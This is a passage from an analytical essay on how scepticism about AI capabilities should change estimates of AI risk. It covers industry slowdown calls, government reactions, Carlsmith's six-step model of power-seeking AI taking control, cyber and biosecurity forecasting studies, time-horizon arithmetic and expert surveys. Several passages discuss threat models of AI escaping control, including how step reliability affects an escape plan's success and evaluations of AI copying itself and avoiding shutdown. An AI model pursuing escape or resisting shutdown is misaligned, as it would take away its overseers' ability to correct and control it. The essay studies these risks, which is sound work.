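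The warnings have also led people inside the industry to ask for a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. So far these are only requests, whereas the investment and the new models already exist. If the companies do slow down, the warnings will have had the opposite effect from the one Marcus describes.

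Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing changes in investment after prominent warnings with those after successful products, or by checking companies' internal records for what executives feared when they approved the spending. Until somebody does this, Marcus's account reasonably explains why some companies exist, but there is little evidence that it explains why they spend so much.

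### Preparation or misdirection by governments

Bareis and colleagues recount that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that later helped to draft California's bill SB 1047. The bill dealt partly with models more advanced than any then known to exist, and critics complained that it steered American policy towards speculative threats and away from existing problems. However, Swoboda and colleagues found only thin evidence that such warnings distract institutions.

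Marcus describes a more worrying kind of misdirection, in which governments hear that AI is immensely powerful and decide they must have it. By his account, Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so insistent partly because of the hype, though he has no direct evidence of this, and Hegseth may simply have found the models useful. Marcus fears that armies will use unreliable AI in war and kill people by mistake. If he is right, warnings about AI's power helped to create the situation in which its unreliability is most dangerous.

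The American government's position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

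The warnings may have had some effect, since a president who still thought the danger was entirely a hoax would have little reason to talk about guardrails. But the timing alone isn't enough to establish this, because the president was also hearing about cyberattacks and competition with China. The task force also counts as preparation only if it can act. Its name suggests it will focus on future systems, but an office under the director of national intelligence could as easily work on getting powerful AI for the United States as on making AI safe.

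Amodei set out a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models, and accept evaluators inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

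The evaluators and delays might well burden a new competitor more than Anthropic, but the law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training.

Some parts of the plan would be useful even if the warnings are exaggerated. Thais, who regards talk of imminent AGI as hype, also wants independent audits of AI systems, provided that the auditors don't take the developers' word that the systems work. Outside tests can show that a hospital program misses too many patients, or that a hacking model is as dangerous as its maker says. But the waiting period has little purpose unless AI can greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI, so someone who rejects that claim would have little reason to accept the delay.

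The cost of being wrong is not the same on both sides. Suppose that a 90-day wait costs $100 billion in delayed benefits and that the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $20 trillion. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than half a percentage point, since 0.5% of $20 trillion is $100 billion. Someone who first thought that the wait would lower the chance by two points, and who then discounts the warnings by half, still has one point left and should support it. Someone who discounts them by 90% is left with 0.2 points and should oppose it. (These figures are invented too.)

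A government that dismisses the warnings also loses time. It can announce a task force within weeks, but hiring people who can evaluate an advanced model and passing a law that gives them access take longer. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants. An operator may have time to diagnose a fault that develops over several minutes, but one that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

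Preparation could also raise the chance of a disaster if American companies wait for 90 days and a less careful competitor in China overtakes them. Whether this would happen depends on how far ahead the American companies are and whether China would agree to similar limits. Discounting the companies' claims about their own models does not settle either question.

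## Carrying a capability discount through to a risk estimate

Doubts about AI's abilities are a reason to lower some risk estimates and raise others, so their effect on a person's overall estimate depends on which dangers it includes. To work out the effect, one can split the estimate into parts, change the parts that the doubts affect, and add everything up again.

### Three factors for each kind of risk

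An AI system can cause a disaster by a given date only if a system with the necessary ability exists by then, somebody deploys it or gets access to it, and harm follows. The risk is the product of three probabilities:

risk = chance of the ability × chance of deployment or access, given the ability × chance of harm, given both

The overall estimate is the sum of these products for failure risk, misuse risk and loss-of-control risk. Suppose Nadia is estimating the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills at least a million people by the end of 2030. Her figures are invented, as are Victor's later on.

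| | Ability | Deployment or access | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Misuse | 60% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Loss of control | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

Nadia puts the probability that AI is capable enough to cause a disaster by failing at 100%, because today's systems are already good enough that somebody might let one run a power grid or a missile-warning system. She sees a 20% chance that somebody puts an AI in charge of a system where a mistake could kill a million people, and a 10% chance that such a mistake then happens.

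Her total is 10%. Adding the three risks double-counts futures in which two of the disasters happen, but the error is minor with numbers this small. If the risks are independent, the exact figure is 9.7%.

### Which factor each discount changes

If AI's present ability is lower than Nadia thought, the systems needed for misuse and loss of control are less likely to exist by 2030, so she should lower those two figures in the ability column. Her figure for failure stays at 100%. If people still give the system the same jobs, the chance of harm from failure rises, but if its faults discourage them from using it, the chance of deployment falls.

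Lower reliability also raises the chance of harm from failure. Its effect on misuse depends on whether a criminal can try again. A criminal with only one chance would find a hacking tool that works in 20% of attempts much less useful than one that works in 50%. Over ten independent attempts, however, the less reliable tool succeeds at least once 89% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the better tool.

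An AI system that tried to escape human control might get only one chance. A ten-step plan would have a 90% chance of working if each step had a 99% chance of success, but only a 35% chance if each step had a 90% chance. Unreliability therefore makes a successful escape less likely, although an erratic system may also be more likely to do something its makers did not intend.

Slower progress lowers the chance that AI will gain a new ability by a given date. It has little effect on failure risk, except that people may use today's unreliable systems for longer.

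The number of people with access can matter as much as ability. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the risk from biological weapons has been low because only a few hundred virologists come from the top programmes and they have had little desire to start a pandemic. If chatbots gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the chance of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude, though sceptics doubt that chatbots can do this.

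### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

The best-known model of this kind concerns loss of control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the path into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy | 65% |
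| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

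The product is about 5%. Only step 1 concerns whether the ability will exist, and Carlsmith invites readers with a different forecast to substitute their own number. Halving Carlsmith's number to 32.5% lowers the product to 2.6%, while being certain that such AI will exist by 2070 raises it to 7.9%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in AI progress cannot fully explain the increase, because the total stays just below 10% even if step 1 is set to 100% and the percentage point or two he suggests for scenarios outside the six steps is added. He must also have become more pessimistic about what would happen once such AI existed.

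A capability discount can affect the later steps too. Much of Carlsmith's hope at step 4 comes from "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people before systems can do a trillion dollars of damage. Slower progress would leave more time for these warnings and for a response, so changing only step 1 would understate how much the risk falls. But he expects people to deploy dangerous systems partly because they may overestimate their ability to control them. If hype exaggerates how controllable AI is, step 3 becomes more likely.

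Carlsmith also describes problems with multiplying many steps. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so a longer list tends to produce a lower final probability. When he tried low and high values for each step, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Halving step 1 would halve the result, which is a small change compared with that range.

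### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

Recent work on misuse starts from measured AI capabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) models a criminal group that uses targeted emails to break into a large American company. It multiplies the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage (getting in, installing malicious software and achieving the group's aims), and the damage from a successful attack.

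Cybersecurity experts estimated one of these factors, the chance that a group that has got in succeeds in creating and installing the software. They were given five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest one their AI model could solve. They assumed that the criminals had access to the model, so their estimates did not include the chance of getting past its safeguards.

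Professional forecasters put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised that estimate to 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Discounting claims about AI doesn't change the criminals' 25% chance of succeeding without it. Suppose somebody claims that a new model raises their chance to 60%, and a sceptic believes it provides only half the claimed help. The sceptic should use 42.5%, halfway between 25% and 60%. Halving AI's contribution multiplies the risk by about 0.7. Even if the model were useless, the risk would still be 25%, about 0.4 times the claimed level.

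Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The experts worked in two groups, which had the same information about the model's abilities but disagreed about the danger. One group thought that a model able to solve the puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real attacks were much messier than puzzles, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about two hours, the first group's final estimates ranged from 32% to 45%, while both estimates from the second group were 30%.

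*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to nine attack scenarios. It first estimates the risk when criminals make little or no use of AI, then how much AI changes each part of an attack. It combines many random draws from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the overall result is. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate each part of a model at five levels of AI ability, so someone who distrusts a company's claims can look up the estimate for a less capable system without rebuilding the model.

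### What happened to forecasts of an epidemic

Researchers have observed forecasters applying a capability discount in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that asked 46 biologists and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

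A later experiment tested whether AI helped people in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI completed all three core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, more than five times the true figure. The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that did at least $1 trillion of damage or killed at least 100,000 people.

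Three months later, 65 of them learned the result and gave new estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept their original estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

This large error about AI's usefulness made little difference, probably in part because the outbreak could start with a laboratory accident or with people who were already skilled. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the forecast was for 2028.

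When the participants imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. At 50% with AI, it rose to 1.3%. Their risk estimates moved in the same direction as ability, but by a much smaller proportion.

The participants' estimates differed from each other by far more than they changed in these revisions. In the first survey, a quarter of the participants put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

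### The same discount for two people

Nadia now reads evidence that convinces her that AI is overhyped. She raises the chance of harm from failure from 10% to 15%, lowers the chance of the ability needed for misuse from 60% to 42%, and lowers the chance of the ability needed for loss of control from 50% to 15%. These changes multiply the three risks by 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively.

Victor reads the same evidence and applies the same multipliers. He had also estimated a 10% chance of disaster, but he worried mainly about unreliable AI in power grids and weapons systems.

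| | Multiplier | Nadia before | Nadia after | Victor before | Victor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1.5 | 2% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Misuse | 0.7 | 3% | 2.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Loss of control | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total | | 10% | 6.6% | 10% | 11.4% |

Nadia's total falls by about a third, while Victor's rises. They started with the same total and agree about the evidence, but their estimates move in opposite directions because they had always disagreed about where the danger lay. For anyone with a total of 10% and a misuse risk of 3%, this discount raises the total if the initial failure risk was above about 4.8%.

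The result for Victor depends on people continuing to deploy the systems. If the evidence also halved the chance that somebody would put unreliable AI in charge of a power grid or weapons system, the multiplier for failure would be 0.75 and Victor's total would fall to 6.9%.

### Why severity needs its own figures

Nadia and Victor counted every disaster that kills at least a million people, so a blackout that kills a million and a takeover that kills everyone count equally in their totals. Suppose, for simplicity, that a failure would kill 1 million people, misuse 10 million, and loss of control all 8 billion. Victor's discount raises his estimate of the chance of a disaster from 10% to 11.4%, but it lowers the expected number of deaths by about 70%, from 80 million to 24 million. He could truthfully say that AI now seems more dangerous to him, if he means the chance of a disaster, or less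 dangerous, if he means expected deaths.

Expected deaths have the opposite problem, because about 99% of Victor's 24 million come from loss of control, the danger with the least direct evidence. If his failure risk doubled from 9% to 18%, expected deaths would rise by less than half a percent, even though a disaster that kills a million people would be twice as likely. A government deciding whether to allow AI in its power stations needs to know that failure risk. Someone reporting an estimate should therefore give a separate probability for each kind and size of disaster.

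Carlsmith's steps make it possible to carry a capability discount through to an estimate of loss-of-control risk. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives a 13.5% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Including the fifth gives a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power. These are very different events, so calling either figure Carlsmith's "risk of AI catastrophe" would leave unclear which one is meant.

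### How much time a discount buys

A disagreement about ability can also be a disagreement about dates. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that companies overstate it by a factor of k. Reaching any given level then takes log₂(k) more doublings than they claim, where log₂(k) is the number of times one must double 1 to reach k. The delay is

delay = d × log₂(k)

Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, someone who thinks AI has only a quarter of the claimed ability should expect each milestone about 7 months later, because a factor of four is two doublings.

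A large gap between two estimates of AI's time horizon often amounts to only a few months of progress. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. At the current pace, AI would go from 15 hours to 40 in about five months.

Some sceptics propose much larger discounts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performed in real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If Naam's ratios are right and both benchmark and real-work horizons double every 3.6 months, AI's performance in real work lags its benchmark performance by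 18 or 19 months.

Naam considers the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. This could matter a lot at such a high success rate. If one task in ten was impossible, AI would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. But Naam also argues that AI is improving more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, in which case the delay will keep growing. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every 7.2, a 33-fold gap today will be 66-fold in about seven months.

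A discount on the pace of progress can delay a forecast more than a discount on present ability. Going from the current 27-hour horizon to one of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, requires 6.2 doublings. At the claimed pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At half that pace, it would take about 45 months, until the summer of 2030. Someone who accepts the claimed pace but cuts the present horizon to a quarter would expect to reach 2,000 hours in about 30 months.

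According to METR (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A sceptic who expects a return to that pace would get almost the same date as one who assumes half the claimed speed, so halving the speed is not an extreme assumption.

AI progress could slow if companies stop increasing their computing power so quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that time horizons depend on the computing power used to train models and on better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms requires experiments that also use computing power. Under these assumptions, if computing power for training and for experiments grows together, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power.

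One forecast, based on OpenAI's own spending projections, is that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implied. The delay for an 80% success rate is longer, at seven years, because AI will be further from that goal when progress slows and must cover more of the distance at the slower pace. Tests on two families of models were broadly consistent with the theory behind the forecast, although they suggested that the benefit of more computing power might level off somewhat in the largest models.

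### From a delay to a probability

A delay lowers a risk estimate only if it pushes the danger past the date in the estimate. Suppose Nadia had thought the ability needed for loss of control was equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2029 to December 2032, which gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If she now thinks companies overstate ability by a factor of 4, she should shift the whole period 7.2 months later, which lowers the chance to 35%.

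To justify the 15% she actually chose, she would have to assume a delay of almost 17 months, which at the current pace means that companies overstate ability by a factor of about 25. If her deadline were 2040, neither delay would matter, because she would still be certain that the ability would arrive in time. The multiplier of 0.3 therefore depends on her deadline as well as on how much she thinks companies exaggerate.

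Nadia's long-term estimate would fall if people used the extra time to make AI safer, because harm would then be less likely even if the ability eventually arrived.

### Where the delay formula fails

The formula assumes that ability keeps doubling at a constant rate, that companies overstate it by a constant factor, and that danger begins at a known level. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI system would need to escape human control or help someone start an epidemic. If some danger begins at 5 hours, AI systems have already passed that threshold even after the discount, because dividing the current 27 hours by 4 leaves 6.75 hours.

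The same proportional change in time horizon can also represent different changes in capability, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to what METR had assumed, which gives some support for using the formula at today's horizons.

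Correcting the measurements sometimes weakens the sceptics' case. When ErnestScribbler took account of people's failed attempts at METR's tasks, the time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, which brings each milestone forward by one or two months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look too short and could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

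Progress might also stop. If time horizons level off at 500 hours, AI will never reach 2,000 hours, and a forecast that only delays the date will be wrong however long the delay. Someone who sees a 20% chance of this should put the probability of reaching 2,000 hours at no more than 80% for any deadline.

Progress might also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was contributing to Anthropic's research. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's main conclusion was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most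 of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI keeps shortening the time it takes to improve AI, a capability discount delays a milestone by less. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away and a discount by a factor of 4 adds two more. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the discount would delay the milestone by 7.2 months. If instead the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the two added doublings would delay it by about 3.6 months.

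This also challenges the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, whose model explicitly excludes such a feedback loop. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power, which rules out the view that computing limits would prevent any large speed-up. He still thinks it plausible that these limits will slow progress later, and he considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

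The formula is least useful for abilities that time horizons do not measure. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. METR's newer tests include tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America reported that in one of these tests, AI models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

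AI's programming ability doubles every 3.6 months, but the other abilities that matter for risk may not improve as fast. A takeover might require AI to deceive people for months or judge how a government would react, and other risks depend on how well AI can help a novice in a laboratory. Participants in a study by Parry and colleagues expected the success rate of novices with AI to rise from 7% in a 2026 trial to 11% in a 2030 trial, less than one doubling in four years.

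## What forecasters who expect less from AI say about its risks

Researchers have asked forecasters both what they expect AI to be able to do and how dangerous they think it will be. Those who expect less from AI often think catastrophe is less likely, but most of their disagreement with more worried forecasters is about what would happen after very capable AI exists. They also expect some lesser harms, such as online fraud, to grow even if AI progresses slowly.

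### Sceptics and worriers who agreed about capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it a 3% chance. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, but neither persuaded the other much about extinction.

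The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

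Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or collapses for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants gave a reason for lowering their estimates that was unrelated to the debate: politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

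Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the sceptics' figures imply a risk of about 0.13% once it exists (0.12% ÷ 0.90), and the concerned group's imply about 23% (20% ÷ 0.88). Swapping the two groups' capability forecasts would therefore barely change either group's estimate of the risk. This calculation is rough, because the median forecasts of capability and of risk may come from different people.

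The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about when AI would become more powerful than humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of that gap reflects different views of AI's capabilities, since some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. But the groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

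Expecting less from AI explains only part of the gap, and nobody has measured how much. Questions about progress in many AI abilities were not among those most likely to bring the groups together. One of the most promising questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

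### The same people over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted more kinds of disaster. These included a halving of the population because AI pursued the wrong aims, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or at least one of these other disasters, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant.

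The concerned group's estimate for 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the thousand-year question was only a third higher. Both the period and the list of disasters had changed, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Forecasts for the year 3000 also deserve little trust, and many participants said they had no confidence in their long-range answers. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% for 2100 does not mean they believed AI was safe, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

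The definition of catastrophe also affects the comparison. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive in a working economy, that would probably be an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition, but it would not meet the 2023 study's definition. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI.

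### What the institute's panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Participants answered separately for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

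| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a panellist accepts these figures, thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignores everything in between. Her risk estimate for 2100 is 6%. If she then decides that AI is overhyped and gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, her estimate drops to 2.8%. Even if she rules out rapid progress entirely, her estimate will still be 2% unless she also changes her mind about the risk under slow progress.

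Slower AI progress lowers forecasts of cybercrime much less than it lowers forecasts of catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. That is a drop of a third, compared with 80% for the estimate of catastrophe by 2100. Some of the increase expected under slow progress would presumably happen without AI.

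The panel also considered smaller disasters, defined as AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They considered these errors, which are a failure risk, more likely to cause such a disaster than deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

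Superforecasters no longer expect little from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey, in April and May, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

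Those answers are predictions of what other panellists will think, which is easy to overlook. The institute itself misdescribed a question of this type, and revised its launch report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed.

Even the experts' forecasts of capability have looked too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. In the eighth survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. These errors give experts a reason to put more weight on the table's rapid row, but they don't show whether the 10% in that row is right.

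Someone who expects AI to be less capable should lower their estimates of its benefits as well as of some of its risks. In the tenth survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

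### Why the pattern does not prove a cause

Across the panel's three groups, those who expected faster progress also thought a major AI disaster more likely. This correlation doesn't prove that their views on progress caused their views on risk.

Suppose 50 forecasters believe the world usually changes slowly, expect human-level AI around 2080 and put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. Another 50 trust long theoretical arguments, expect such AI by 2035 and put the risk at 20%. Early dates and high risk are very strongly correlated. But if new evidence convinces one of the first 50 that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, she may keep her risk estimate at 0.1% because she still thinks governments, armies and the difficulty of killing 8 billion people will prevent extinction.

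Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume change is slow and to doubt arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Friends and colleagues may also influence forecasters' views, since one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Fear of AI can also affect how people judge its abilities, because someone who already fears it may pay more attention to its successes than to its blunders.

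A better test is to change what people believe about AI's capability and see how their risk estimates change. Parry and colleagues came close to this when they told 65 forecasters how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory, and 30 kept the same estimate of the risk of an outbreak. Another approach is to have the same people consider both slow and rapid progress, as the panellists did. Differences in temperament cannot explain why their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of five between the two scenarios. But the estimates are still guesses about how the world works, and a panellist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation without being told to.

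Surveys of AI researchers suggest that their risk estimates can stay the same even when they expect advanced AI sooner. When AI Impacts repeated its 2022 survey in the autumn of 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe was 5% in both surveys. One reason may be that this question had no deadline, so an earlier date need not change the answer unless it leaves too little time to prepare.

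### A theory of slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have explained in more detail than most what it means to expect less from AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to transform the economy, but over decades. They considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and thought people could keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

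They argue mainly that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides on the essay use language models as an example. The models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Individuals then start to build simple apps with the editor, and people adapt to what it makes possible only after that. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to test it, train its staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

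This theory does not depend on AI being bad at things. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. In July 2026, Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers that he was not an AI sceptic and that AI's capabilities in programming and research were advancing very rapidly (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He mostly discounts claims about how quickly AI's abilities will change the rest of the world.

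The essay gave no probabilities, so its view of catastrophe can't be compared with the sceptics' 0.12% or the panel's 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor did plan for accidents, misuse, arms races and AI that pursues the wrong aims. They proposed resilience, which means being able to limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong. They criticised nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It also warns that governments that fail to invest in resilience may have to take more extreme and less effective measures later.

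For hacking, nonproliferation would mean stopping criminals from obtaining a model like Mythos, and resilience would include repairing software faster and keeping backups. The British cyber agency found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the recent AI-assisted attacks, which supports resilience. It is harder to see how a society would recover from an engineered disease that spread before anyone noticed it, or from a superintelligence that had already taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the possibility of such a takeover, so the strength of their plan depends on their reasons for rejecting it.

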